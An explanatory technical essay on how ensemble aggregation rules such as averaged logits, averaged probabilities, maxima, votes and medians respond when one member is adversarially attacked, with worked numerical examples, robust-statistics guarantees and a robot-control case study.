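# How one attacked network can decide an ensemble's output when logits are averaged or maximised

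## Ensembles, the rules that combine them, and two ways to attack them

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that all process the same input, together with a formula that combines their outputs into one answer. Engineers build ensembles because the combined answer is usually more accurate than a single model's, but it may not be harder to corrupt. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) argued in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that, under the usual formulas, an attacker can make an ensemble classify a photograph of a dog as "car" by pushing just one model's output far enough towards "car".

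### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes one number, called a logit, for each class it can recognise. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, so a classifier for it computes ten logits. A logit can be any real number, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

Many uses call for probabilities instead. The softmax function supplies them by exponentiating every logit and dividing by the total:

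$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2, 0.5 and 2.2 become probabilities of 0.41, 0.09 and 0.50. Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits.

Softmax preserves the order of the classes' logits but not the distances between them. With two classes, a lead of 5 logits gives the leading class a probability of 0.993, and a lead of 50 gives it one barely distinguishable from 1. Much of the argument about ensembles depends on this compression.

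### Five rules for combining members

An ensemble consists of $N$ models, called its members. Member $i$ gives class $k$ the logit $z_k^{(i)}$ and the probability $p_k^{(i)}$. An aggregation rule turns these numbers into one score per class, and the ensemble predicts the class with the highest score.

| Rule | Score for class $k$ |
|---|---|
| Mean of logits | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_k^{(i)}$ |
| Mean of probabilities ("soft voting") | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_k^{(i)}$ |
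| Max over members | $\max_i z_k^{(i)}$ (or the same with probabilities) |
| Majority vote ("hard voting") | number of members whose top class is $k$ |
| Per-class median | median of $z_k^{(1)}, \dots, z_k^{(N)}$ |

The rules mostly agree on easy inputs, but they can also each give a different class. *StableTTA* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) gives an example in which the same three sets of logits lead to class 3 under majority vote, class 2 under the mean of probabilities and class 1 under the mean of logits. The invented numbers below also lead to a different class under each rule.

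| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A, logits | 2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Member B, logits | 2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Member C, logits | 2 | 4 | −5 | 2 |
| Mean of logits | 2.00 | 1.67 | −0.20 | 1 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Max over members | 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Per-class median | 2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3 |

Members A and B each rank class 3 first by a narrow margin, so class 3 wins the vote and the median. Member C gives class 2 a high probability, while A and B give class 3 a probability of only about one half, so class 2 wins the mean of probabilities. Class 1 wins the mean of logits, although no member ranks it first, because C's logit for class 3 is −5. If that logit were 2, class 3 would win the mean of logits by 2.13 to 2.00, even though C would still predict class 2 and A's and B's logits would be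 unchanged.

Li and colleagues also derived a formula for how often the mean of logits and the majority vote disagree, assuming two classes and normally distributed logits. The two rules disagree more often as the logits spread further apart, and simulations closely matched the formula. An attack that moves some members much more than others increases this spread, so the choice of rule should matter more under attack than on ordinary inputs.

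Three of the five rules belong to a single family. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, study the generalised mean of the members' probabilities,

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(p_k^{(i)}\right)^r\right)^{1/r},$$

rescaled so that the classes sum to one. Setting $r = 1$ gives the mean of probabilities. Letting $r$ go to infinity gives the maximum. As $r$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which amounts to the mean of logits: the logarithm of a member's probability for a class is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for every class, so averaging the logarithms ranks the classes just as averaging the logits does. The geometric mean also has a known pessimistic streak. A near-zero probability from any one member pulls the combined score for that class towards zero, which is what C's −5 did to class 3.

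### Why averaging became the default

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) did much to establish the modern case for averaging neural networks. Its method trains several networks on the full training set, each from a different random starting point and with the data in a different order, then averages their probabilities. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, a single network's top prediction was wrong for 22.2% of test images. The error rate fell to 19.1% with five networks and 18.7% with ten, so most of the gain came from the first five.

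The probabilities also improved. The negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.789 with ten. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, larger ensembles spread their probabilities more evenly over the digit classes, as they should, since letters belong to none of them.

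Razafindralambo and colleagues proved that for any $r$ from 0 to 1, the logarithm of the combined probability is at least the average of the members' logarithms, on every input. That range includes both kinds of averaging but not the maximum. If two classifiers each give the true class a probability of 0.9 but split the remainder as 0.03 and 0.07 in one and 0.07 and 0.03 in the other, the maximum yields 0.9, 0.07 and 0.07. These sum to 1.04, so rescaling cuts the true class to about 0.87, below the 0.9 that both members gave it.

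Neither of the two averages consistently gives a higher likelihood than the other. The best value of $r$ was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on images of skin lesions, 0.6 to 1 on film reviews and about 1.4 on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10.

In recent work, combining logits tends to give better accuracy than combining probabilities. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (Burenko and Vetrov, 2026) combined networks that work from different kinds of data, such as the sound and the picture of a video clip. It compared ensembles of two to eight members on CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors speak lines with various emotions. At every size, the mean of logits was the most accurate rule and the plain mean of probabilities was the least accurate. The mean of probabilities ranked between them when each network's confidence was first adjusted to better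 match how often it was right.

Li and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent advantage for averaging logits. They fed one network ten altered versions of each image and combined the ten outputs. For a ResNet-50, a common image network, with mixup (blending in a second image), the mean of logits reached 89.3% accuracy, the mean of probabilities 87.4% and majority vote 82.9%. With mirror flips the two averages tied at 81.0%, and with pasted-in patches the mean of probabilities was slightly ahead. The images in each batch mostly shared a class, so blending them gave away some information about the correct class and inflated the higher figures. The outputs also came from one network rather than ten, so this is weaker evidence about true ensembles than the CREMA-D comparison.

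Practitioners say they prefer logits because of the compression described above. *HEDGE* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images built from five models, averages logits with fixed weights because softmax would flatten large differences between the models into nearly equal probabilities. Burenko and Vetrov explain that a network tends to produce larger logits when it is right than when it is wrong, so when some members err, the large logits of the correct ones can dominate the ensemble's prediction.

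That is a virtue as long as large logits go with correct answers. An attacker can try to break the association.

### Two ways to attack an ensemble

In an input attack, the adversary alters the input slightly and every member receives the altered version. With images, the usual limit is on how much each pixel value can change. A colour image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The standard limit on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, and the result still looks like the original to a person.

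To choose the changes, a white-box attacker, who knows the members' internal weights and the aggregation rule, uses gradients. The gradient of the loss (a number that grows as the correct class loses probability) gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel value. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train sturdier ones. One step is

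$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ for the current image $x^t$ and the correct class $y$, keeps only its sign for each pixel value, and moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value that is too far from its original to the nearest allowed value. For example, if the limit is 8 and a value that started at 100 is now 107, a step of 2 takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. The attacker repeats this many times, often from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

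The step as written is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the adversary picks the wrong class in advance and steps to raise its probability. In a transfer attack, an attacker without white-box access computes the change against another system and hopes that it also works on the system under attack. In each case, a defence is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under attack.

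An attacker usually computes the loss from the ensemble's combined output. When that output is the mean of the logits, the gradient passes through every member, so the attack is not confined to one. An attacker who targets a single member may still change the others' outputs, because all members receive the same altered pixels.

In output replacement, the adversary controls what one or more members report and leaves the input unchanged. This is a realistic threat when separate parties run the members, or when each member has its own sensor that someone could spoof. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses a typical set-up in which 17 participants each contribute a classifier's output and 4 of them are adversarial. In one of its attacks, logit flipping, the adversaries report logits that have been reversed and doubled.

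Output replacement is not bounded by ε. The only limit is the output format. A logit can be any number, a set of probabilities must sum to one, and a vote can name only one class. The honest members perform as usual. Output replacement therefore tests a rule's arithmetic more or less in isolation, while an input attack also tests the networks' weaknesses.

### The claim and its two parts

Fort and Lakshminarayanan write that averaging either logits or probabilities leaves an ensemble open to "being swayed by an outlier prediction by a single member" or a small subset of members, which they call "a single point of failure". They write that when logits are averaged, an attacker can concentrate on one network until its logit for the target class dominates the ensemble. They expect the effect to be "even more pronounced" when the ensemble takes the maximum over its members.

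Their proposed remedy, CrossMax, is a sixth rule. It subtracts from each member's logits that member's highest logit, so that no member gains from an inflated scale. It then subtracts, for each class, the highest remaining value any member gives it, and finally takes the per-class median. (When the members are layers of a single network, which differ in quality, a high-ranking value such as the third highest replaces the median.)

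In *E-SMAD*, Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026) average the logits of three networks as a defence and argue that this makes the decision less sensitive to adversarial changes. Their results show little difference between the ensemble and its members. On CIFAR-10, in their best configuration, projected gradient descent succeeded on 88.7% of images against the ensemble and on an average of 87.8% against its members. For a weaker one-step attack, the rates were 34.9% and 36.4%. However, all their attacks were untargeted, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan's argument is about targeted attacks.

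The claim is that ensembles using these rules fail under attack because one member dominates. Robust accuracy is enough to check whether they fail, but not whether one member is the cause. When an ensemble of ten labels a dog "car", nine members may still favour "dog", and a majority vote would have given the correct label. Or all ten may favour "car", and no reasonable rule would help.

The second case is not unusual. One altered image often fools many separately trained networks, a tendency called shared vulnerability, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan also note that attacks transfer readily between models. Their supporting experiment, on ten networks, compares robust accuracy under different rules, so it gives direct evidence on the first statement but only indirect evidence on the second. Separating the two explanations requires counting how many members were still right when the ensemble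 was wrong.

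## How far one member can move a mean or a maximum

One attacked member can make an ensemble misclassify an input only if the aggregation rule gives that member's output enough weight. Suppose an attacker can set one member's logits to any values, while the other members work normally. The attacker wants the ensemble to choose a target class $t$ instead of the correct class $c$.

### What the attacked member needs under each rule

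A member's margin is its logit for the correct class minus its logit for the target class, $m_i = z_c^{(i)} - z_t^{(i)}$. It is positive when the member prefers the correct class. Under the mean of logits, the ensemble's margin is the average of the members' margins, so the target beats the correct class when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i < 0.$$

The attacked member therefore needs a negative margin larger than all the honest margins together. If nine honest members each favour the correct class by 5 logits, the tenth must favour the target by more than 45. With 99 honest members it must do so by more than 495. Since a logit can be any real number, a large enough value always exists, but every added member raises the price. (The target also has to beat the remaining classes, but an attacker with full control can lower the member's logits for those too.)

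In an input attack, one member needs a smaller lead to decide the output, because all members receive the altered pixels and the other members' margins usually shrink too. If nine margins fall from 5 to 1, the tenth member needs a lead of only 9. Whether attacks on real networks produce such lopsided logits is an empirical question.

Under max over members, the attacked member only has to give the target a higher logit than any honest member gives the correct class, and keep its own logit for the correct class below its target logit. The honest members' margins do not matter. If the highest honest logit for the correct class is 6, a target logit of 6.1 is enough, whether the ensemble has five members or five hundred. An extra honest member helps only if it gives the correct class a higher logit than the other honest members do. An honest logit of −50 for the target does not help, because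 it does not change the maximum. This arithmetic supports Fort and Lakshminarayanan's expectation that the maximum is the weaker of the two rules.

The mean of probabilities is much harder to move. Let $g_i = p_c^{(i)} - p_t^{(i)}$ be a member's probability gap, which lies between −1 and 1. Each member adds $g_i/N$ to the ensemble's gap, so an attacked member can contribute at most $1/N$ against the correct class, however extreme its logits. An attacker who controls $f$ members can flip the decision only if

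$$\sum_{\text{honest } i} g_i < f.$$

One attacked member among five can change the averaged output to the target class only if the honest members' gaps between the correct class and the target average less than 0.25. For example, if four honest members give the correct class 0.6 and the target 0.4, a fifth that is certain of the target brings the averages to 0.48 and 0.52. If the honest gaps average $g$, the attacker needs more than a fraction $g/(1+g)$ of all the members. That is about half when the honest members are nearly certain of the correct class, and about a tenth when their average gap is 0.1.

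Fort and Lakshminarayanan's warning covers both kinds of averaging. When probabilities are averaged, however, a single attacked member can decide the output only on inputs where the others are nearly undecided. Such inputs are not rare with hundreds of classes, where the leading class may have a probability of 0.3, and an input attack can create more of them.

Taking the maximum of probabilities removes this protection. The attacked member decides the outcome if it is even slightly more confident in the target class than any unattacked member is in the correct class. A majority vote gives the attacked member one vote whatever its logits, and a per-class median does not depend on how extreme an outlying value is, which is why both rules have formal guarantees against a corrupted minority.

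### Five members, worked through

Suppose there are three classes, where class 1 is correct and class 2 is the attacker's target. Four unattacked members each produce the logits (6, 1, 0), which correspond to probabilities of 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. The table gives the ensemble's scores for class 1 and class 2, in that order, for three versions of the attacked fifth member. Bold marks the cases where class 2 wins.

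| Rule | Fifth member (0, 7, 0) | Fifth member (0, 24, 0) | Fifth member (−24, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of logits | 4.8 to 2.2 | **4.8 to 5.6** | **0 to 1.0** |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.79 to 0.21 | 0.79 to 0.21 | 0.79 to 0.15 |
| Max of logits | **6 to 7** | **6 to 24** | 6 to 1 |
| Max of probabilities | **0.991 to 0.998** | **0.991 to 1.000** | 0.991 to 0.731 |
| Majority vote | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
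| Per-class median of logits | 6 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

At (0, 7, 0) the attacked member's largest logit is only 1 above the honest members' 6, yet both max rules fail. The maximum of probabilities would fail even at a target logit of 5.4, because the attacked member gives less probability to its other two classes than the honest members give to theirs. The mean of logits still picks the correct class, since the honest margins sum to 20 and the attacked member's is −7.

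When the attacked member's logits are (0, 24, 0), its margin exceeds 20 and the mean of logits fails too. The mean of probabilities hardly changes, because that member's probability for class 2 was already 0.998. Raising the logit by another 17 can add at most 0.002 to that probability, and only a fifth of the increase reaches the average. Practitioners avoid softmax because it compresses large logit differences, but here that compression protects the ensemble.

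Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, proved that with two sources and a yes/no question, the mean of probabilities and the mean of logits always reach the same decision. Under either rule, "yes" wins exactly when the two probabilities for it sum to more than 1, so the more confident source decides. An experiment with two models and two classes therefore cannot reveal any difference between the decisions of the two means. With a third member, the means can disagree. If two members give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.001, the average probability is 0.60 and the correct class wins. Its logit margins are 2.2, 2.2 and −6.9, which average −0.8, so it loses under the mean of logits.

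### Adding a constant to one member's logits

Adding the same number to all of one member's logits does not change the ensemble's prediction under either kind of averaging. For example, adding 10 to all three logits of one member in a five-member ensemble raises every class's mean logit by 2, so the ranking stays the same. The member's probabilities do not change, so the mean of the probabilities does not change either.

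Adding the same constant to all of one member's logits can change the result when an ensemble takes the maximum of logits. Suppose a fifth member has logits (0, 0.1, 0), which give class 2 a probability of 0.36 and each of the others 0.32. It does not change the winning class, because the honest members' logit of 6 for class 1 is far higher. Adding 10 to each of its logits makes them (10, 10.1, 10), and class 2 wins by 10.1 to 10. The fifth member now decides the outcome on its own, although it has no more evidence for class 2 than before. The maximum of probabilities is immune to this change, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the member's probabilities the same.

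A per-class median can also change its decision. Let three members have these logits for two classes:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | 8 | 3 |
| Member B | 2 | 6 |
| Member C | 4 | 2 |
| Median | 4 | 3 |
| Member C after subtracting 10 | −6 | −8 |
| New median | 2 | 3 |

Class 1 wins before the subtraction and class 2 wins after it, although A and C both still prefer class 1 and no member's probabilities have changed. This happens because the median is computed separately for each class, so it can compare logits from different members, which may not share a common zero. In the five-member example above, the honest members have identical logits, so the median cannot change.

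A constant offset like this can arise without an attack. Networks usually learn from a loss computed on their probabilities, which the offset does not affect, so training does little to constrain it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call the offset arbitrary and, for that reason, subtract each member's highest logit in the first step of CrossMax.

The subtraction removes an offset but not a difference of scale. In the five-member example, it turns the honest logits into (0, −5, −6) and the attacked (0, 24, 0) into (−24, 0, −24). Class 2 still has the highest mean, by −4.0 to −4.8, because subtracting a constant from all of a member's logits never changes which class has the highest mean. A member can no longer contribute a positive logit to any class, but it can still contribute an arbitrarily negative one. CrossMax relies on its final median to handle such values.

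Here the full procedure ties classes 1 and 3 at 0, with class 2 behind at −5. When the honest members are identical, the second subtraction, made class by class, removes the low score they all give class 3. Small differences between the honest members would break the tie in favour of class 1.

### How one member can veto the correct class

The third version of the attacked member, (−24, 1, 0), differs from an honest member only in its logit for class 1, the correct class. It gives class 2 a probability of just 0.73, and the honest members all give it less than 0.01. Class 2 still has the highest mean logit, because the attacked member lowers the mean for class 1 to that of class 3. Any class 1 logit below −19 would have been enough. Both max rules give the correct class, because low values don't affect a maximum.

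The reason is that the mean of logits amounts to a geometric mean of the members' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. If $\bar z$ stands for the averaged logits,

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\bar z)_k = \frac{\prod_i \left(p_k^{(i)}\right)^{1/N}}{\sum_j \prod_i \left(p_j^{(i)}\right)^{1/N}}.$$

A product is small if any of its factors is small enough. Four of the five members give class 1 a probability of 0.991, but the attacked member gives it about one in a hundred billion, which lowers the ensemble's probability for class 1 to 0.21 even after the fifth root.

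Statisticians studied this formula as a way to merge the opinions of several experts long before anyone averaged neural networks. Genest and Zidek (1986) surveyed that literature in *Combining Probability Distributions*. In it, the mean of probabilities is called the linear opinion pool, and the rescaled geometric mean is called the logarithmic opinion pool. Razafindralambo and colleagues describe the logarithmic pool as "even dictatorial".

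Less extreme numbers show the same tendency. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one forecaster who assigns two outcomes 0.001 and 0.999 and another who assigns 0.5 to each. The logarithmic pool is about 0.03 and 0.97, while the linear pool is 0.25 and 0.75. An undecided forecaster has a margin of zero, so it does almost nothing to offset a very confident one.

Averaging logits can limit the effect of a faulty member when the fault leaves it undecided. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) considers five forecasts of the same question, one of which fails, for instance because a network connection times out. For a prediction of about 0.95, the failure lowers the result by about 9 percentage points if probabilities are averaged, but only about 4 if logits are averaged. These figures are consistent with counting the failed forecast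 as 0.5. However, a member that fails by becoming certain distorts a mean of logits far more than a mean of probabilities.

Supporters of the logarithmic pool regard its sensitivity to low probabilities as an advantage. An expert who calls an outcome nearly impossible may well know something, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the pool partly because it gives weight to such judgements. In that work's three-outcome example, one expert puts an outcome at 36% and another at 5%, and the pool gives 15%, where a plain average would give 20.5%. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, compared a range of methods on simulated geological data and found that logarithmic pooling predicted best and linear pooling worst, using honest sources and weights fitted to the data.

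There is also a formal argument for the logarithmic pool. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain regularity conditions, it is the only pool that gives the same result whether the members update on shared evidence before pooling their probabilities or pool first and then update the result. The logarithmic pool has this property because Bayes' rule adds the same amount to every member's logit for a given class, and so adds that amount to the average too. Anyone who requires this consistency therefore also has to accept the veto that the logarithmic pool gives each member.

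Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine two equally expert racegoers, one of whom thought it very likely that a certain horse won yesterday and the other very unlikely. Both then read that it won. Elkin and Pettigrew argue that the first should now count for more, but the logarithmic pool rules this out by keeping the weights fixed. Linear pooling makes the adjustment automatically. If the two had equal weights and put the probability of yesterday's win at 0.8 and 0.2, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2.

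Restricting the range of probabilities is a simple way to limit the veto. Allard and colleagues point out that the logarithmic pool breaks down when one source gives an event a probability of 0 and another gives it 1, and they suggest keeping every probability within a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. With two classes, that caps a member's margin at 6.9 in either direction. One attacked member can then overturn four honest ones only if their margins sum to less than 6.9, which means they give the correct class an average probability of about 0.85 or less. Under the mean of probabilities the threshold is 0.625, so the cap narrows the difference between the two rules but does not remove it.

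The generalised mean, whose order $r$ runs from 0 (the mean of logits) through 1 (the mean of probabilities) to infinity (the maximum), connects the veto with the weakness of the maximum. Suppose the fifth member gives class 2 a probability of 1 and the other classes 0, against the same four honest members as before. Class 2 wins if $r$ is below about 0.06, because the fifth member's zero for class 1 acts as a veto, or above about 151, because the small difference between 1 and 0.991 becomes decisive. It loses in between. This safe range shrinks as the honest members give class 1 a lower probability. If they give it only 0.7, and class 2 almost nothing, the upper limit falls from 151 to about 3.9.

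### Overconfident members without an attacker

The arithmetic is the same whether an attacker or a quirk of training produces the large logits. Multiplying all of a member's logits by a positive number multiplies its margin by that number but doesn't change its top class or its accuracy, so testing each member's accuracy separately would not reveal the problem. Suppose the members typically have margins of the same size, except that one member's logits are $s$ times larger. When that member is wrong and all the others are right, the mean of the logits gives its wrong answer if $s$ is greater than $N-1$. In an ensemble of five, a member with logits more than four times too large effectively decides the output alone.

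Tammet and colleagues calculated how much weight such members should have. In their model, two sources have independent evidence on a yes/no question, and each overstates its log-odds (equal to its margin when there are two classes) by its own factor $k$. The exact correction weights each source by $1/k$. A plain average weights both sources by 1/2, which is right if both double their log-odds. If one doubles them and the other multiplies them by ten, the weights should be 1/2 and 1/10, so the plain average gives the second source five times too much influence. Networks trained on the same data do not have independent evidence, so these weights are at best a guide for them, but the point about unequal scales still applies.

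In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) measured how much overconfident members can harm an ensemble even when none has been attacked. They trained four very different classifiers to recognise handwritten digits and combined them under several rules. One of these, the product rule, multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, and it chooses the same class as the mean of logits when all classes are equally common.

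| Classifier or rule | Digits classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Structural classifier | 90.85 |
| Neural network | 93.20 |
| Gaussian classifier | 93.93 |
| Hidden Markov model | 94.77 |
| Median of probabilities | 98.19 |
| Mean of probabilities | 98.05 |
| Majority vote | 97.96 |
| Max of probabilities | 93.93 |
| Product | 84.69 |

Multiplying the classifiers' probabilities did worse than every individual classifier. Kittler and colleagues attribute this to a veto effect, in which any classifier that gives the correct digit a probability of zero makes the product zero. They list twenty digits that the best single classifier, a hidden Markov model, got wrong and the mean of probabilities got right. For fifteen of them, the model gave the correct digit a probability that rounded to 0.00. For eleven of those, at least two of the other three classifiers gave the correct digit a probability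 above 0.9.

Taking the maximum lost nearly all the benefit of combining, scoring 93.93%, the same as the Gaussian classifier alone. The match may be a coincidence, but it would also result if the Gaussian classifier were usually the most confident of the four and so supplied the maximum. In the same list of twenty digits, the Gaussian classifier gave the correct digit a probability of 1.00 sixteen times.

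Kittler and colleagues also attribute the difference between the product and the mean to how sensitive each is to small errors. In a product, each member's error counts relative to the probability it distorts. Suppose three members give a class 0.9 and a fourth should give it 0.1 but gives it 0.05. The product falls by half, while the sum falls from 2.8 to 2.75, or by less than 2%. They conclude that adding probabilities is "remarkably robust". Their analysis assumes that errors are small compared with the probabilities, which is reasonable only for classifiers that have not been attacked. They note that an outlier can shift the average enough to cause a wrong decision, and they offer the median as a remedy.

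The figure of 84.69% probably overstates the danger for ensembles of modern networks. Whenever an image matched none of the structural classifier's stored patterns, the classifier gave every digit a probability of zero, so the product was also zero for every digit. Softmax never yields an exact zero. The usual training loss also penalises a network heavily for giving the correct class a tiny probability, so the extreme values that trigger a veto should be uncommon on ordinary inputs. That would explain why Burenko and Vetrov found the mean of logits the most accurate rule on their video clips, although the closely related product rule came last on handwritten digits.

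Taking the maximum can hurt an ensemble even when its members barely differ. Razafindralambo and colleagues copied a trained CIFAR-100 network and added small random amounts to each copy's logits for every class except the correct one, so the copies nearly agreed on the correct class and differed slightly on the rest. The maximum gave the worst likelihood of all the generalised means they tried, as it did in their example of two classifiers that agree on the true class.

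Temperature scaling, a standard remedy for honest members, divides each network's logits by a constant fitted to make its confidence match its accuracy. This can bring a member whose logits are five times too large back into line with the others, but it does not bound the logits. If the constant is 5, an attacker who needs a margin of −20 after scaling must produce −100 before it. This is no obstacle to an attacker who can replace the network's output, but it may be a considerable one to an attacker who can only alter pixels.

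## When a corrupted minority cannot change the decision

Statisticians measure a rule's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the values that an adversary must control to move the result without limit. For a mean, one value out of $N$ is enough, and its breakdown point is usually given as zero because $1/N$ approaches zero as the ensemble grows. The median has a breakdown point of one half.

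### What the median guarantees

If an adversary controls fewer than half of the values, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest values. Suppose the adversary controls two of five values. The median is the third in order. If it were above every honest value, it and the two values above it would all belong to the adversary, who has only two. The same argument rules out a median below every honest value. This holds however extreme the adversary's values are, so a logit of a million does no more harm than one just outside the honest range.

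A small minority can move the median even less. If one of 17 members is attacked, the median score for a class always falls between the 8th and 9th of the 16 honest scores. With four attacked members, it falls between the 5th and 9th of the 13 honest scores.

This protection loses some precision when nobody attacks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which pools measures of feature importance from many models, reports that it takes about 57% more models to reach the same stability. Averaging after discarding the top and bottom 5% of values loses very little precision, but it tolerates corruption in only 5% of the models.

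The breakdown point describes the mean of logits well but not the mean of probabilities, which one member cannot move without limit.

Nor does staying within the honest range always preserve the decision. In this invented example, members D and E are under attack:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | 5 | 3 |
| Member B | 6 | 4 |
| Member C | 7 | 5.5 |
| Member D (attacked) | −100 | 100 |
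| Member E (attacked) | −100 | 100 |
| Per-class median | 5 | 5.5 |

All three honest members prefer class 1, and both medians are within the honest range, yet class 2 wins. A majority vote would have chosen class 1 by three to two. With two of five members attacked, a per-class median is guaranteed to choose the correct class only if every honest score for that class is higher than every honest score for any rival.

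### A test on robot arms

In *Median Temporal Ensembling*, Jiang (2026) tested the range guarantee on simulated robots. The control network plans a short sequence of movements from camera images, then makes a new plan a few steps later, before the old one runs out. Several plans therefore cover each moment, typically seven or eight in the main set-up. The standard method executes a weighted mean of their predictions. Jiang replaced that mean with the median of each coordinate of the movement.

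The members here are predictions one network made at different times from different images. An attacker can control how many members are corrupted by altering only some of the images. Jiang used projected gradient descent to make small changes to a run of consecutive observations in every seven.

In one task, the robot had to put a can into a bin, which it always did when there was no attack. When the attacker altered three observations in every seven, the robot succeeded in 33.5% of 200 episodes with the mean and 67.5% with the median. Across 25 combinations of task, settings and level of corruption, the median never did worse than the mean, and it did significantly better in 15 after a correction for multiple comparisons. The weights did not cause the mean's lower success rate, because in a smaller comparison a weighted and an unweighted mean both succeeded 60% of the time, while the median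 succeeded 88% of the time.

Jiang also checked the guarantee directly in 53,704 time steps at which the attacker had corrupted some of the predictions but fewer than half. The median never left the range of the clean predictions, while the mean left it 81–93% of the time. When exactly half were corrupted, the median left the range 71–84% of the time, because an even number of predictions has two middle values and one of them may be the attacker's.

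The median also kept its advantage under a stronger attack. With 50, 200 and 500 attack steps, it recovered between 75% and 82% of the success that the mean had lost. Jiang compared this with a defence that trains the network's image encoder to react less to altered images. Against a published attack that places a patch in the scene, that defence recovered 44% of the loss on the can task, but only 7% after Jiang retrained the patch with a larger step size. The encoder's training is meant to limit the response to a change of a given size, whereas the median limits the effect of a given number of corrupted predictions, whatever their size.

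But an attacker can still do harm within the honest range. Jiang simulated an attacker who, at moments when the guarantee held, replaced every corrupted prediction with the value that moved the median farthest. On a task in which the robot fits a square nut onto a peg, success fell from 98% without an attack to 83.5% when three in seven observations were corrupted. It fell to 65% when the attacker kept pushing in the same direction from one moment to the next. About one episode in three therefore failed, although Jiang concludes that the attack does not make the task fail.

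Faults can have the same effect without an attacker. When two camera frames in every seven were blank, success on the can task was 51% with the mean and 69% with the median, compared with 100% with a working camera. Jiang explains that a blinded network often outputs a wrong movement that is still within the clean range, so taking the median does not reliably exclude it.

### From a nearby average to the same class

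For classifiers, *Robust Federated Inference* builds its guarantee on a property called robust averaging, which *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had introduced for training models on many computers, some of them faulty. Suppose that up to $f$ of $N$ members may report anything, with $f$ below half of $N$. Let $S$ be any group of $N-f$ members, and let $\bar v_S$ be the average of their outputs. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every such group,

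$$\left\|F(v_1,\dots,v_N)-\bar v_S\right\|^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{N-f}\sum_{i\in S}\left\|v_i-\bar v_S\right\|^2.$$

The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average. The sum on the right measures how much the group's members disagree. The condition must hold for every group because nobody knows which members are honest. If the honest members agree exactly, the right side is zero and the rule must return their common answer. An ordinary mean violates the condition because a single attacked member pulls it away from that answer.

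The per-class median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all pass. The trimmed mean discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest scores for each class and averages the rest, so with 17 members and $f=4$ it averages the middle nine. The geometric median treats each member's output as a point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. *RoPoLL* (2026) compares it with the mean for panels of language models that grade answers. In one simulated fault, a judge returns zero on every criterion, as can happen when software fails to read its reply. The mean shifted towards zero in proportion to the share of faulty judges, while the geometric median stayed close to the true scores when fewer than half were faulty.

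The constant $\kappa$ expresses how much of the honest members' disagreement can turn into error. For the trimmed mean,

$$\kappa=\frac{6f}{N-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{N-2f}\right),$$

which is 0.43 for one attacked member out of 17 and 3.85 for four. No rule can bring it down to zero, and *Fixing by Mixing* proves a lower bound that applies to all of them. A simple case shows why there has to be one. Suppose 13 members give a class the score 0 and four give it 1. If the 13 are the honest ones, the rule must return 0. But the four may be honest along with nine of the others, and the average of that group is 0.31. A rule that returns 0 is then wrong by 0.31, which forces $\kappa$ to be at least 0.44.

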